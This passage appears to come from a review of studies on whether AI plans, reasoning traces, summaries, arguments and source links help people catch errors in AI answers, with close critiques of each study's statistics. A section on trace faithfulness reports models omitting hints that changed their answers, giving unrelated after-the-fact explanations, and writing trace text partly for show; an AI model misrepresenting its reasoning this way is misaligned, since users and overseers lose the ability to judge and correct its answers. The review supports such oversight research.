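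For each task, participants saw a plan and a finished draft, which the researchers had prepared with GPT-4o. Two of the plans were sound. The other three each contained one planted error: a wrong step, a missing step or a set of irrelevant steps. Each draft followed its plan, so the error appeared there too. Participants rated how ready the output was, responded to the prompt for their group, rated the output again and wrote feedback for the AI. If participants accepted a plan or draft with a planted error in their feedback, the researchers counted this as overreliance.

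| Group | People | What they had to do before the final rating | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 60 | Click "Proceed" | Between the extremes |
| Assumptions | 45 | Choose a step and identify an assumption behind it | Lowest |
| What-if | 50 | Name the most critical step and consider what would happen if it changed or failed | Highest |
| Both | 59 | Answer the assumptions prompt, then the what-if prompt | Between the extremes |

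The assumptions prompt therefore worked best. Its advantage over the what-if prompt was statistically significant (*p* = 0.008 after a correction for multiple comparisons), and the reported effect size implies a gap of at most about 20 percentage points. But neither group differed significantly from the people who only clicked "Proceed," so the assumptions prompt may have helped, the what-if prompt may have done harm, or both may be true. People in the assumptions group also wrongly rejected sound drafts least often, although the differences were not significant, so there is no sign that the prompt merely made them suspicious of every draft.

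#### A contradictory analysis

These comparisons treat each person's judgments of several tasks as if they came from different people. The researchers also ran a statistical model that accounts for repeated judgments and for differences between people and tasks, and its results seem to reverse the finding. In the model, the odds of accurate feedback with the assumptions prompt were less than half the odds with no prompt.

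The reversal looks like a labelling error. The model ranks the four groups in exactly the opposite order to the raw results, though the paper describes the two as consistent. The model also shows more accurate feedback on tasks with planted errors, while the raw results show less accurate feedback on those tasks. Both contradictions would disappear if the model actually predicted inaccurate feedback, not accurate feedback as the paper says. The model would then be the study's best evidence for the assumptions prompt, because people would have made fewer mistakes with that prompt than with none. The paper does not settle whether the label is wrong, so the comparison with no prompt remains uncertain.

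Dropout may also have affected the results. The researchers assigned participants to the four groups in turn, so the groups should have started at almost the same size, yet 60 people finished without a prompt and only 45 finished with the assumptions prompt. At least a quarter of the assumptions group must have left. If the less patient people quit, those who stayed might have found more errors whichever display they saw.

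#### Effort and helpfulness

The prompts did not significantly change how demanding people found the tasks overall. Participants rated the assumptions prompt as the least mentally demanding of the three, but the difference was significant only compared with answering both prompts. This is encouraging because people are more likely to put up with a feature that takes little effort.

Participants rated the two prompts together as more helpful than either one alone, although the combination did not significantly reduce overreliance. The abstract states that people considered the what-if prompt more helpful than the assumptions prompt, but the results section reports no significant difference between them.

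In separate interviews, 12 people tried both prompts and also worked without either. Six preferred the assumptions prompt, four preferred the what-if prompt and one preferred neither. One person had skimmed a draft and did not know how to begin checking it. The assumptions prompt led them back to a step of the plan, where they realised the AI had assumed it had information that was missing from the source. Another found the what-if prompt "more mental work than I expected." Five of the 12 had started with the draft and paid little attention to the plan until a prompt made them look at it. Many also went back to the source material.

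The two prompts called for different kinds of thinking, but they also gave participants different information. For the assumptions prompt, GPT-4o had written possible assumptions for every step, and participants could choose one from a list or write their own. The what-if prompt used the same general questions each time. The assumptions group therefore received specific information about the plan, some of which may have pointed toward the planted error. The comparison of three summaries had a similar imbalance, since only the Specification listed the agent's assumptions. A fairer test would show every participant the same list and ask only some of them to respond to it.

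#### Errors that are not in the plan

Participants in this experiment answered the prompts after the draft was finished, so the results apply to reviewing finished work. People might respond differently if they had only a plan to approve. Without a draft, they couldn't notice a bad step by its consequences, but they might read the plan more closely.

Ghosh and colleagues also made sure that each draft matched its plan, so the draft contained the same error as the plan and no others. This excludes a common failure, in which an agent makes new errors while carrying out its plan. Someone who questioned the assumptions behind the aquarium plan might have told the agent that the family lived in Washington State, but could not have objected to the $30 youth ticket, because the agent had not yet guessed the price.

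## Reasoning traces, summaries and arguments for and against an answer

A reasoning trace can reveal mistakes that a plan cannot, because the model writes the trace while working out the answer. In the invented aquarium example, the trace might include the sentence "I can't find a youth price, so I'll assume $30." But traces are long, and this sentence would be one of hundreds that sound just as reasonable.

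Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested whether reasoning traces help people spot wrong answers in *Evaluating the False Trust engendered by LLM Explanations*. Their figures for traces support neither their conclusion that traces are "persuasive but not informative" nor their conclusion that only arguments for and against an answer help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

### Answers that people could not check

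The researchers recruited high-school graduates online and gave them mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from the entrance exam for the Indian Institutes of Technology. They wanted people who could follow an explanation but not solve the problem themselves. This avoids a weakness of the checklist study, in which many participants did the agent's task on their own. However, participants could have looked for help elsewhere, and a few may have known how to solve some of the problems.

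Each person judged eight answers from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of the answers were wrong. Four of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the other four at random from a larger set. Participants said whether each answer was correct and earned $0.25 for every accurate judgment, on top of $3 for taking part. There were five groups of about 25 people, each with a different display:

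- **Bare answer:** the problem and R1's answer.
- **Reasoning trace:** the full text that R1 produced before answering.
- **Summary:** a version of the trace in under 250 words, written by GPT-4o-mini.
- **One-sided argument:** up to 250 words on why the answer is correct, written afterwards by another model, DeepSeek V3.
- **Two-sided argument:** up to 250 words on why the answer might be correct and up to 250 on why it might be incorrect, also by DeepSeek V3.

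The trace and its summary are process-based because they are presented as the steps that led to the answer. The two kinds of argument are outcome-based because they concern whether the answer is right. An answer shown without any explanation is neither. The summary is closest to what OpenAI, Google and Anthropic show their users, who do not see the raw trace.

The process-based and outcome-based displays have much in common for exam problems. For an integral in the paper, the trace and the one-sided argument both use the same symmetry rule and integration by parts. The trace also includes R1's expressions of doubt and repeated checks, but neither display contains anything like a screenshot that a reader could compare with the outside world.

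| Display | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| Reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Summary | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| One-sided argument | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| Two-sided argument | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

People who saw the trace accepted many more right answers than people who saw the bare answer, and almost exactly as many wrong ones. The trace therefore seems to have helped them confirm right answers without helping them catch errors. The one-sided argument better fits the description "persuasive", because people accepted more answers with it, both right and wrong. People accepted the fewest wrong answers with the two-sided argument, but they told right answers from wrong ones about as well as people who saw the trace.

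The paper also states that only the two-sided argument led people to accept more right answers and reject more wrong ones than the bare answer did, but the summary did both as well. These results do not suggest that process-based displays are generally worse, although the process-based Flowchart came last on wrong answers in the comparison of three summaries.

### What "false trust" measures

Palod and colleagues' main measure is "false trust," the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Wrong-answer acceptance, by contrast, is a share of all the wrong answers. With *p* again for the share of correct answers, *R* for right-answer acceptance and *W* for wrong-answer acceptance,

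false trust = (1 − *p*) × *W* ÷ [*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × *W*].

The percentages in the paper are consistent with 24 people in the bare-answer group, who judged 96 right and 96 wrong answers. They accepted 58 of the right answers and 52 of the wrong ones, so false trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was 52 out of 110, or 47.3%. The 25 people who saw the trace accepted 75 of 100 right answers and 54 of 100 wrong ones, so their false trust was 54 out of 129, or 41.9%. Their false trust was lower only because they accepted more right answers, since they were no better at rejecting wrong ones.

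False trust is useful to someone who has accepted an answer and wants to know how likely it is to be wrong, but it depends on how often the model is right. If nine in ten answers were correct and people behaved as they did in the experiment, false trust would be about 9% with the bare answer and 7% with the trace. Wrong-answer acceptance would still be 54% in both cases.

The paper's introduction says that traces and one-sided arguments "significantly increased false trust" compared with the bare answer. Its tables show the opposite:

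| Display | False trust |
|---|---|
| Bare answer | 47.3% |
| One-sided argument | 43.9% |
| Summary | 43.6% |
| Reasoning trace | 41.9% |
| Two-sided argument | 40.9% |

According to a footnote, false trust was highest with the bare answer, possibly because participants knew too little to judge an answer without an explanation. That may be true, but it would mean that explanations helped. The appendix repeats the percentages and compares every display only with the two-sided argument, so no test in the paper supports a significant increase over the bare answer. The claim in the introduction may be about how often participants accepted wrong answers, but then it would hold only for the one-sided argument, where the difference is less than four points.

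### How much the samples can show

With about 100 judgments of wrong answers per group, each wrong-answer acceptance rate has a margin of error of roughly 10 percentage points, and the difference between two groups has a margin of about 14 points. The trace could therefore have reduced or increased acceptance of wrong answers by as much as 14 points without this experiment detecting it. The two-sided argument's advantage over the bare answer, about seven points, is also well within that margin. An 80% chance of detecting a seven-point difference would require roughly 730 judgments of wrong answers per group, or more than 180 people.

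These margins assume that the judgments were independent, but each person judged four wrong answers, and some people accept almost anything. If judgments by the same person had a correlation of 0.2, a margin of 10 points would grow to about 12. Half of the judgments of wrong answers were also about the same few problems, so one unusually convincing mistake could affect the results considerably.

The clearest difference between the trace and the bare answer was that people accepted right answers more often with the trace, by 15 points (95% interval about 2 to 28, if the judgments were independent). The difference in discrimination was also about 15 points, but its interval, roughly −4 to 34, includes zero.

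Palod and colleagues report that the two-sided argument did significantly better than at least one other display on three measures. People rated it helpful more often than the trace or the summary. In a statistical model that allows for differences between people and problems, the odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.73 times as high with the one-sided argument as with the two-sided one (*p* = 0.017), and the odds of an accurate judgment were 28% lower with the bare answer than with the two-sided argument (*p* = 0.032). But direct comparisons of the rates, given in the appendix, are compatible with no effect in both cases. For example, accuracy was 7.3 points higher with the two-sided argument than with the bare answer, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0.

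A model that accounts for repeated judgments should normally give wider intervals than a calculation that treats every judgment as independent. The paper's model gives narrower ones, and the researchers do not explain why. The two-sided argument may well expose errors better than the one-sided one, but the experiment has not established this.

### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve the problem with more time, or could not solve it. The table shows the share of accurate judgments, with false trust in brackets.

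| Display | Knew the answer | Might solve it | Could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 80.0% (29.2%) | 47.4% (51.0%) | 46.7% (54.3%) |
| Reasoning trace | 63.6% (33.3%) | 61.7% (41.3%) | 58.9% (43.9%) |
| Summary | 79.2% (21.4%) | 51.8% (44.9%) | 57.0% (48.1%) |
| One-sided argument | 76.9% (33.3%) | 61.0% (37.3%) | 51.2% (53.6%) |
| Two-sided argument | 61.5% (28.6%) | 64.0% (35.7%) | 56.7% (45.9%) |

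Palod and colleagues conclude that traces and summaries help most on familiar problems, and that two-sided arguments help most when people doubt their ability to solve the problem. Their figures only partly support this. People who said they knew the answer did better with no explanation than with the trace, and people who could not solve the problem did slightly better with the trace than with the two-sided argument.

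The column for known answers contains too few judgments to support any conclusion. The paper does not report the counts, but the percentages are consistent with 35 judgments for the bare answer, 24 for the summary, 13 for each kind of argument and 11 for the trace. People in the bare-answer group therefore claimed to know the answer to 18% of their problems, compared with about 6% in the trace group. They gave these ratings before seeing each answer, so the difference probably arose because the bare-answer group included, by chance, a few more knowledgeable or confident people.

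Leaving out the problems people claimed to know brings the data closer to the situation the experiment was meant to create. The following counts fit all the percentages in the paper.

| Display (unknown problems, calculated) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | 41 of 79 (52%) | 45 of 78 (58%) |
| Reasoning trace | 69 of 93 (74%) | 51 of 96 (53%) |
| Summary | 55 of 87 (63%) | 48 of 89 (54%) |
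| One-sided argument | 68 of 94 (72%) | 55 of 93 (59%) |
| Two-sided argument | 60 of 88 (68%) | 43 of 91 (47%) |

Here too, people accepted no more wrong answers with the trace than without it. People shown only the answer accepted wrong answers slightly more often than right ones. With nothing else to judge by, they should accept both about equally often, so the difference may be due to chance. If so, it makes all the explanations look more useful than they are.

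### When people found the trace helpful

After each judgment, participants who had seen an explanation said whether it had helped them understand how the model reached its answer. They said yes for 83.0% of the one-sided arguments, 72.4% of the two-sided arguments, 64.0% of the summaries and 56.5% of the traces. The one-sided arguments ranked highest even though DeepSeek V3 wrote them from only the problem and R1's answer, so they could not show how R1 had reached it. Participants were reporting a feeling of understanding, and short, tidy arguments gave them that feeling more often than the model's own reasoning did.

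That feeling went along with poor judgment when people read traces. These counts also follow from the paper's percentages.

| Display and rating (calculated) | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Trace, helpful | 55 of 62 (89%) | 43 of 51 (84%) |
| Trace, not helpful | 20 of 38 (53%) | 11 of 49 (22%) |
| Two-sided argument, helpful | 53 of 73 (73%) | 30 of 66 (45%) |
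| Two-sided argument, not helpful | 12 of 23 (52%) | 15 of 30 (50%) |

People who found a trace helpful accepted nearly every answer, right or wrong. This is the experiment's best evidence that traces can persuade people without informing them. People who found a two-sided argument helpful were much better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

But participants rated the explanation after judging the answer, so those who had already decided that the answer was right may have rated the trace as helpful for that reason. Palod and colleagues also warn against taking the better results with unhelpful traces as a sign of good explanations. People who could not follow a trace tended to reject the answer, and a little over half of those answers were wrong.

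Making a reasoning trace easier to read does not necessarily make people's judgments more accurate. *Improving LLM Interpretability with User-Centric Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) tested this with 80 people, who saw a model's reasoning on mathematical word problems either in its usual form or reorganised for the reader. They rated the reorganised version as more useful and easier to use, but their trust and the accuracy of their judgments did not differ significantly between the two.

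### Objections to an answer

Palod and colleagues compare the two-sided argument to peer review, in which reviewers list a paper's strengths and weaknesses and someone else decides whether to accept it. This works well if the weaknesses are real. In the paper's example, R1's value for the integral is right, and the case against it lists possible mistakes that R1 had not made, such as misusing the symmetry rule, getting a sign wrong or forgetting a factor of one half. Nearly the same objections could be made about many other integrals, so they give the reader little reason to doubt one answer more than another.

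Two-sided arguments may still make readers more cautious. The two-sided argument lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 11 points and acceptance of right answers by 6, compared with the one-sided argument. More than half of the reduction on wrong answers could therefore reflect general caution, which a simple warning might also produce. The two-sided argument was also allowed to be twice as long, and the experiment did not separate the effect of length from that of the objections.

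An objection would be more useful if it were based on evidence about the particular answer. In the aquarium example, a model that saw only the question and the $140 answer could suggest that the family might qualify for resident prices, but it could not know that the agent had guessed the youth price. A model with access to the agent's record could find the failed search and point it out. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, which proposes a measure of how well a justification helps people tell right answers from wrong ones, similarly reports that better justifications require outside information suited to the subject.

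In the earlier study *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023), 80 online workers checked factual claims with the help of a language model or a search engine. They relied too much on the model when its explanation was wrong. Two-sided explanations, which gave reasons why a claim might be true and why it might be false, reduced this overreliance, but people did not do significantly better with them than with the search engine.

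Two-sided support can also make people slower and less accurate when the AI is right. *AI at the Front Lines of Platform Governance* (2026) tested "evaluative AI," which sets out evidence for and against possible decisions instead of defending one, with people reporting illegal online content. When the AI made mistakes, people's accuracy fell less than with conventional explanations. When the AI made none, people using evaluative AI were less accurate (82.0% compared with 86.7%) and slower (a median of 236 seconds per decision compared with 204). Evaluative AI also did not reduce excessive removal of content when the AI's advice was too broad.

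One-sided explanations can help people catch errors. *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) used questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test. Without an explanation, people agreed with 62.5% of the AI's correct answers and corrected 27.5% of its wrong ones. With an explanation from a language model, they agreed with 89.2% of the correct answers and corrected 47.5% of the wrong ones, which is still less than half. The explanations may have helped because LSAT questions contain everything needed to answer them, so a careful reader can check each step of the explanation against the text.

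In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), by contrast, explanations appeared to increase people's reliance on an AI's predictions without making their decisions more accurate. People who saw only the prediction already relied more on accurate predictions than on inaccurate ones. Fewer people outperformed the AI when they saw persuasive explanations than when they saw neutral ones or none.

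### Whether a trace reflects the model's reasoning

A trace is faithful if it reflects how the model arrived at its answer. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that a model can give a faithful account of the reasoning behind a wrong answer. A model can also give a convincing account that leaves out what influenced the answer.

Researchers often test faithfulness by adding a hint to a multiple-choice question, such as a remark that an expert favors option B. If the model switches to B, the hint influenced it, and a faithful trace should mention this. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Chen, Benton and colleagues, 2025) used this test. According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), it found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces mentioned the hints that had changed its answers only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's only 39%. Traces that left out the hint tended to be longer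 than those that mentioned it, so a longer trace is not a sign of faithfulness. R1 also produced the traces that Palod and colleagues showed to their participants.

Young ran a similar test on 12 other models whose weights are public, and they acknowledged influential hints between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time, depending on the model. The scoring method also affects the rates, since three ways of classifying the same traces gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart. A keyword search found acknowledgments in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the answers that followed, so a user who sees only the answer would miss many of them.

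Traces can affect a model's answer despite these omissions. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, tested this by inserting sentences into models' traces. When asked for the five greatest scientists of the twentieth century, the models almost always included Einstein. The researchers then inserted a reason to leave him out, either a plausible one or an absurd one about hating humans. Across 50 such questions, the absurd reasons reduced the share of R1's lists that contained the expected item from 99.7% to 26.4%.

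The researchers then asked the models why the item was missing. When the reason was absurd, R1's answers disclosed the real cause in only 5.1% of cases and otherwise gave an unrelated explanation, such as a preference for a variety of scientific fields. When the reason was plausible, its answers disclosed the cause in 35.3% of cases. An explanation that a model writes afterwards can therefore reflect its process less accurately than the trace does, even though participants in the exam experiment found such explanations more helpful.

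Traces for difficult exam problems may also be more faithful than traces for simple factual questions. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) examined the internal activity of R1 and another large model as they wrote their traces. On easy questions that mainly required recall, the researchers could often read the final answer from this activity long before it appeared in the trace, which means that much of the later text was for show. On hard questions with several steps, they found more signs of genuine reasoning, and changes of direction in a trace usually coincided with real shifts in the model's internal state.

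How much faithfulness matters depends on what the user needs to check. A user can confirm that a proof is valid by following its steps, without knowing whether the model found the answer that way. But if an aquarium agent's trace gives $30 as the youth price on the ticket page, the user has to look at the page to confirm it.

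## Which flaws people notice in displayed reasoning

The exam experiment by Palod and colleagues measured whether people accepted wrong answers, but not which mistakes in the reasoning they noticed. In *Critical or Compliant?*, Park, Deng and colleagues (2025) planted known errors in short explanations of moral judgments and asked people whether they saw any. People noticed contradictions and invented details much more often than missing steps, and their trust depended more on the conclusion than on the quality of the reasoning.

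### Planting errors

The researchers took 400 social situations, each a picture with a short description, from a collection that labels them morally acceptable or unacceptable. GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can interpret images, wrote reasoning chains for them, each a short series of steps ending in a verdict. Every situation had one chain whose verdict matched the label and one whose verdict did not. Software and human reviewers confirmed that the chains had no errors. The researchers then left some chains unchanged and planted one error in each of the others by choosing a sentence that mattered to the verdict and changing the chain in one of three ways.

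Suppose a picture shows a man cutting the lock off a bicycle, and the description says the bicycle is his and he has lost the key. A clean chain might read: "A man is cutting the lock off a bicycle. The bicycle is his, and he has lost the key. Cutting your own lock harms nobody. His action is acceptable." The table shows how each error would change the second sentence of this invented chain.

| Version | Second sentence |
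|---|---|
| Clean | "The bicycle is his, and he has lost the key." |
| Omission | None |
| Contradiction | "The bicycle belongs to a stranger." |
| Hallucination | "The bicycle is his, and a police officer has checked his papers." |

Two reviewers examined 120 of the altered chains and found the intended error in 95.8% of them. Each of 800 online workers then saw a single chain and said whether its reasoning contained a factual or logical error. They also rated, from 1 to 7, how much they agreed with the verdict and how much they would trust the system to make similar judgments.

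| Chain | Reported an error | Agreement | Trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 15.5% | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Hallucination | 66.3% | 3.38 | 2.22 |

These figures probably overstate how many people found the planted errors. Participants did not have to say where the error was, and about one in six reported an error in a clean chain. People reported errors in chains with omissions only 24 percentage points more often than in clean chains, compared with 54 points for contradictions and 51 for hallucinations.

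### Why missing steps are hard to see

Readers can point to a contradiction or an invented detail because it is on the page. To notice an omission, they have to work out what the argument needs and then realise that it is missing. The bicycle example still reads smoothly without the sentence about who owns the bicycle: "A man is cutting the lock off a bicycle. Cutting your own lock harms nobody. His action is acceptable." Most readers would assume that the man owns the bicycle, perhaps without noticing that they had, but the same argument could be used to defend a thief.

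Some participants may have noticed the gap but not considered it an error. The description in the example says who owns the bicycle, so a reader could reasonably think the chain had left out something obvious. Park and colleagues acknowledge this possibility. Their question also used the phrase "a factual or logical error," which describes a false statement better than a missing one.

The wording of a prompt can greatly affect how many omissions a language model detects. In one test, a model asked the same general question detected 31% of the omissions. When the prompt first defined the three error types, the model detected 79%, with no more false alarms on clean chains. Telling it to look for missing premises raised detection to 90%, but also raised false alarms from 20% to 50%. People might also find more omissions if they were told what to look for, but they might also see gaps where there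 are none. The experiment did not test this.

Omissions were also the most common error GPT-5.2 identified in unedited explanations from six models. The paper gives conflicting figures for how often they occur. It reports omissions in roughly 56–68% of the explanations, but a later check found errors of any kind in only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations.

### Errors that readers can check

People can be very good at finding errors in short chains of reasoning when they have all the information needed to check them. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, planted wrong calculations and false premises in chains of about four steps. With plain step-by-step text, their 50 participants identified the faulty step 95.5% of the time and reported errors in 7.7% of correct chains. When the chain began with an explicit plan, they identified only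 57.1% of the faulty steps and reported errors in 19.2% of correct chains, although more people preferred this format than any other.

The samples were small, since the percentages are consistent with participants finding 21 of 22 errors in the plain text and 12 of 21 in the format with a plan. Participants could choose "missing reasoning step" as the type of error, but the researchers never planted an error of that type. The high success rate therefore applies to errors that a reader can find by redoing a sum or looking back at the problem.

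*Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces* (Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) included missing steps among nine kinds of error in mathematical explanations. The 125 participants detected 73.5% of errors in ordinary text and 85.6% when an interactive diagram showed how the steps were connected. Nine-tenths of the explanations in the study's collection contained an error, so a generally suspicious reader could have done well without understanding much.

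Even a reader who finds a doubtful sentence may not know whether the model relied on it. In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) removed sentences from reasoning traces for simple mathematical problems and had the models continue from there. They asked 80 people with university degrees which of four earlier sentences, when removed, had changed a later one. Participants chose correctly 29% of the time, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

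### Agreement and trust

In the experiment on moral judgments, people who agreed with the verdict tended to trust the system more, with a correlation of 0.82. People who reported an error tended to trust it less, but this correlation was weaker, at −0.45. Correlations alone cannot show whether agreement caused trust, but the researchers also varied the verdict itself, which provides better evidence.

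| Chain | Trust, verdict matches label | Trust, verdict conflicts with label | Reported an error, verdict matches | Reported an error, verdict conflicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 4.45 | 1.97 | 4% | 27% |
| Omission | 3.72 | 1.98 | 31% | 48% |
| Contradiction | 3.10 | 1.55 | 55% | 82% |
| Hallucination | 3.02 | 1.43 | 51% | 78% |

When the reasoning had no planted error, trust was about 2.5 points lower if the verdict conflicted with the label than if it matched. When the verdict matched, a planted error lowered trust by 0.7 to 1.4 points. People trusted the system more after reasoning with an invented detail and a verdict they were likely to share (3.02) than after reasoning with no planted error and a verdict they were likely to reject (1.97).

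A verdict that conflicted with the label also made people report more errors, including in clean chains. But the gap in error reports between flawed and clean chains hardly changed. For contradictions, it was 51 points when the verdict matched the label and 55 when it did not, and for omissions it fell from 27 to 21. Disagreement seems to have made people more willing to report an error without making them better at recognising flawed reasoning. Some reports of errors in clean chains may also have been justified, since an argument for a verdict most people reject could rest on a premise they consider false.

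People who reported an error in a flawed reasoning chain gave the system an average trust rating of 1.99. Those who reported none gave it 3.12, almost the same as people who had seen a clean chain (3.23). All three averages are below the middle of the scale, so most participants were not especially trusting. Still, some missed the planted error and gave a rating of at least 5 for agreement or trust. The main text reports this group as 27.5% for omissions, 14.5% for contradictions and 13.0% for hallucinations. The appendix gives 35–42% for omissions under the same definition, so the size of the group is uncertain, but in both sets of figures it is much larger for omissions than for the other two flaws.

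#### Confident wording

The researchers also varied how certain each chain sounded, using words such as "might" and "perhaps" in hedged chains and "definitely" and "it is evident that" in confident ones. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged chains, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Trust and agreement barely changed, with average trust at 2.56 for hedged chains and 2.70 for both of the others. Measuring only trust would therefore have missed the effect on how often people reported errors.

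Confident wording made people less likely to report an error, and Park and colleagues conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. But part of the decline may have been a drop in false alarms. The reporting rates for the three tones appear to include clean chains, where any reported error is a false alarm, because they average 46%, close to the 48% average for all four kinds of chain and far below the 58% for the three flawed kinds. The effect of confident wording was largest for omissions, which people already found hardest to detect.

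### Knowledge that the AI lacks

People sometimes know something important that an AI system does not. *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge* (Chen, Gao and Liang, 2025) tested whether people still use this knowledge after seeing the system's reasoning. The 752 participants played hiring managers and predicted whether a company would hire each of 40 job candidates. They could study ten past decisions, and they earned $0.075 for every correct prediction. For each candidate, they made an initial prediction, saw the AI's recommendation and made a final prediction.

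In the first phase, which covered 20 candidates, participants and the AI both saw ratings for education and experience. In the second phase, participants also saw a rating for personality fit, which they knew the AI did not have. The formula that determined the right answers weighted personality fit most heavily, at 1.5, compared with 1.2 for experience and 1 for education.

In one example from the paper, the AI recommends rejecting a candidate rated 1 for education and 3 for experience, because the company had rejected someone rated 4 and 3. The argument leaves out personality fit, though it sounds reasonable. Suppose the earlier candidate had a fit of 1 and the new one has a fit of 5. Their weighted totals are then 9.1 and 12.1, so the company is more likely to hire the new candidate despite the weaker education. A participant could see this only by combining the AI's argument with information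 missing from it.

One group saw only the recommendation, another saw one paragraph of reasoning, and a third saw three paragraphs. The table shows how often each group's final predictions agreed with the AI, and how much more accurate those predictions were in the second phase than in the first.

| Reasoning shown | Agreement, same information | Agreement, extra rating | Gain in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
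| None | 88.7% | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 90.0% | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Extensive | 90.7% | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

All three groups agreed with the AI less once they had the extra rating, so they used their own knowledge. But agreement fell less among people who saw reasoning, and their accuracy improved less. They knew what the AI lacked, because the researchers had told them. They had also made their own prediction first, so they were not simply starting from the AI's recommendation.

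The differences are statistically significant but small. In the second phase, people who saw reasoning agreed with the AI on less than one more candidate out of 20. The largest difference in accuracy gains was 3.2 points, or about two-thirds of a decision over 20 candidates. Even this overstates the harm, because reasoning had made people slightly more accurate in the first phase, when following the AI was usually sensible, so they had less room to improve. Some of the agreement was also not overreliance, since the AI's recommendation was often right.

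Longer reasoning made no measurable difference to agreement, but the experiment only compared one paragraph with three, and neither was a raw reasoning trace. The researchers had a model rewrite the original reasoning from Gemini 2.5 Pro. They asked for three reasons supporting the decision in the long version, and for a clear decision without wording such as "difficult to decide" in the short version. Participants therefore saw something close to a one-sided argument, and the original text might have given them more reason for doubt. Much longer text may also have different effects. *Explaining Too Much?* reports that summaries of reasoning increased trust without improving people's performance, while full traces from one model made performance worse than showing the answer alone did.

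### How far the findings apply to agents

None of these experiments tested an agent that used websites or files. People probably also struggle to notice a missing step in an agent's reasoning, because they have to think of something that is not on the page. In the aquarium example, the step "One visit costs $110" does not show that the youth price was a guess. A checklist could list that price as missing.

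The detection rates are less likely to carry over to agents' traces. Participants could see the picture when they judged the moral chains and the problem when they checked calculations, but someone reading an agent's trace usually has to open a web page to check a claim. Readers would probably catch fewer invented details in a trace alone, though a screenshot of the page beside the claim might help them catch more.

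A similar problem arises when reasoning depends on outside facts. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) describe a reasoning trace that dates the launch of the Hubble Space Telescope to 1992 and subtracts this from 2025. The subtraction is valid, but the telescope was launched in 1990. Nine experienced users they surveyed checked such traces using web searches and their own knowledge. The users also found long traces repetitive and had trouble connecting conclusions to earlier statements, so a contradiction that is obvious in four sentences might go unnoticed in several hundred.

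Some contradictions appear only between traces, so a person who reads a single trace cannot notice them. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues, 2025) found that models sometimes answered "yes" both when asked whether X is bigger than Y and when asked the reverse, with a coherent argument each time. Magentic-UI was similarly inconsistent about whether its users lived in Washington State.

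The hiring experiment is relevant to agents because users often have information that an agent lacks, such as where they live. But participants in the experiment knew exactly which rating the AI lacked, and they had to form their own opinion before seeing its recommendation. A family that asks an agent about annual passes usually doesn't know what information the agent is missing and hasn't formed an opinion before seeing its answer.

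## Sources, contradictions and the effort of checking

To check an agent's answer, people usually have to consult other sources, and products help mainly by linking to them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) found in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that explanations made people more likely to accept a chatbot's answers, whether right or wrong, while links to sources made them less likely to accept wrong ones.

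### Explanations and links tested separately

The 308 participants, recruited online, each answered eight factual questions with two possible answers. For each question, they saw a prepared response from "Theta," an invented chatbot that was wrong half the time. A response could include a paragraph of supporting facts, three links to web pages, both or neither. Each participant saw every combination once with a right answer and once with a wrong one, and the researchers randomly assigned the questions to the combinations. They asked participants not to search the web but allowed them to open the links.

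The supporting paragraphs are outcome-based explanations, but readers may mistake them for process-based ones. In a preliminary study, nine of 16 people thought ChatGPT's explanations described more or less faithfully how it had reached its answers.

| Response | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Discrimination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 points |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 points |
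| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.2 points |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 3.0 points |

People who saw only the answer accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. This happened because the researchers kept only questions that fewer than half of the people in a pilot study got right, so the wrong answers tended to look more plausible. The differences between the rows are therefore more informative than the rates.

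Without links, an explanation raised acceptance of right answers by 11 percentage points, making the odds of acceptance about 1.8 times as high. It also raised acceptance of wrong answers by 4.6 points, but this increase could be due to chance, since each rate is based on 308 judgments and the margin of error is about six points. Links without an explanation lowered acceptance of wrong answers by 10 points, with a margin of error of about seven, and raised acceptance of right answers by six.

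Many chatbots now offer an explanation and links together. When people saw both, they accepted almost as many wrong answers as when they saw the answer alone, but many more right ones. The links seem to have offset the harm done by the explanation without protecting people any further.

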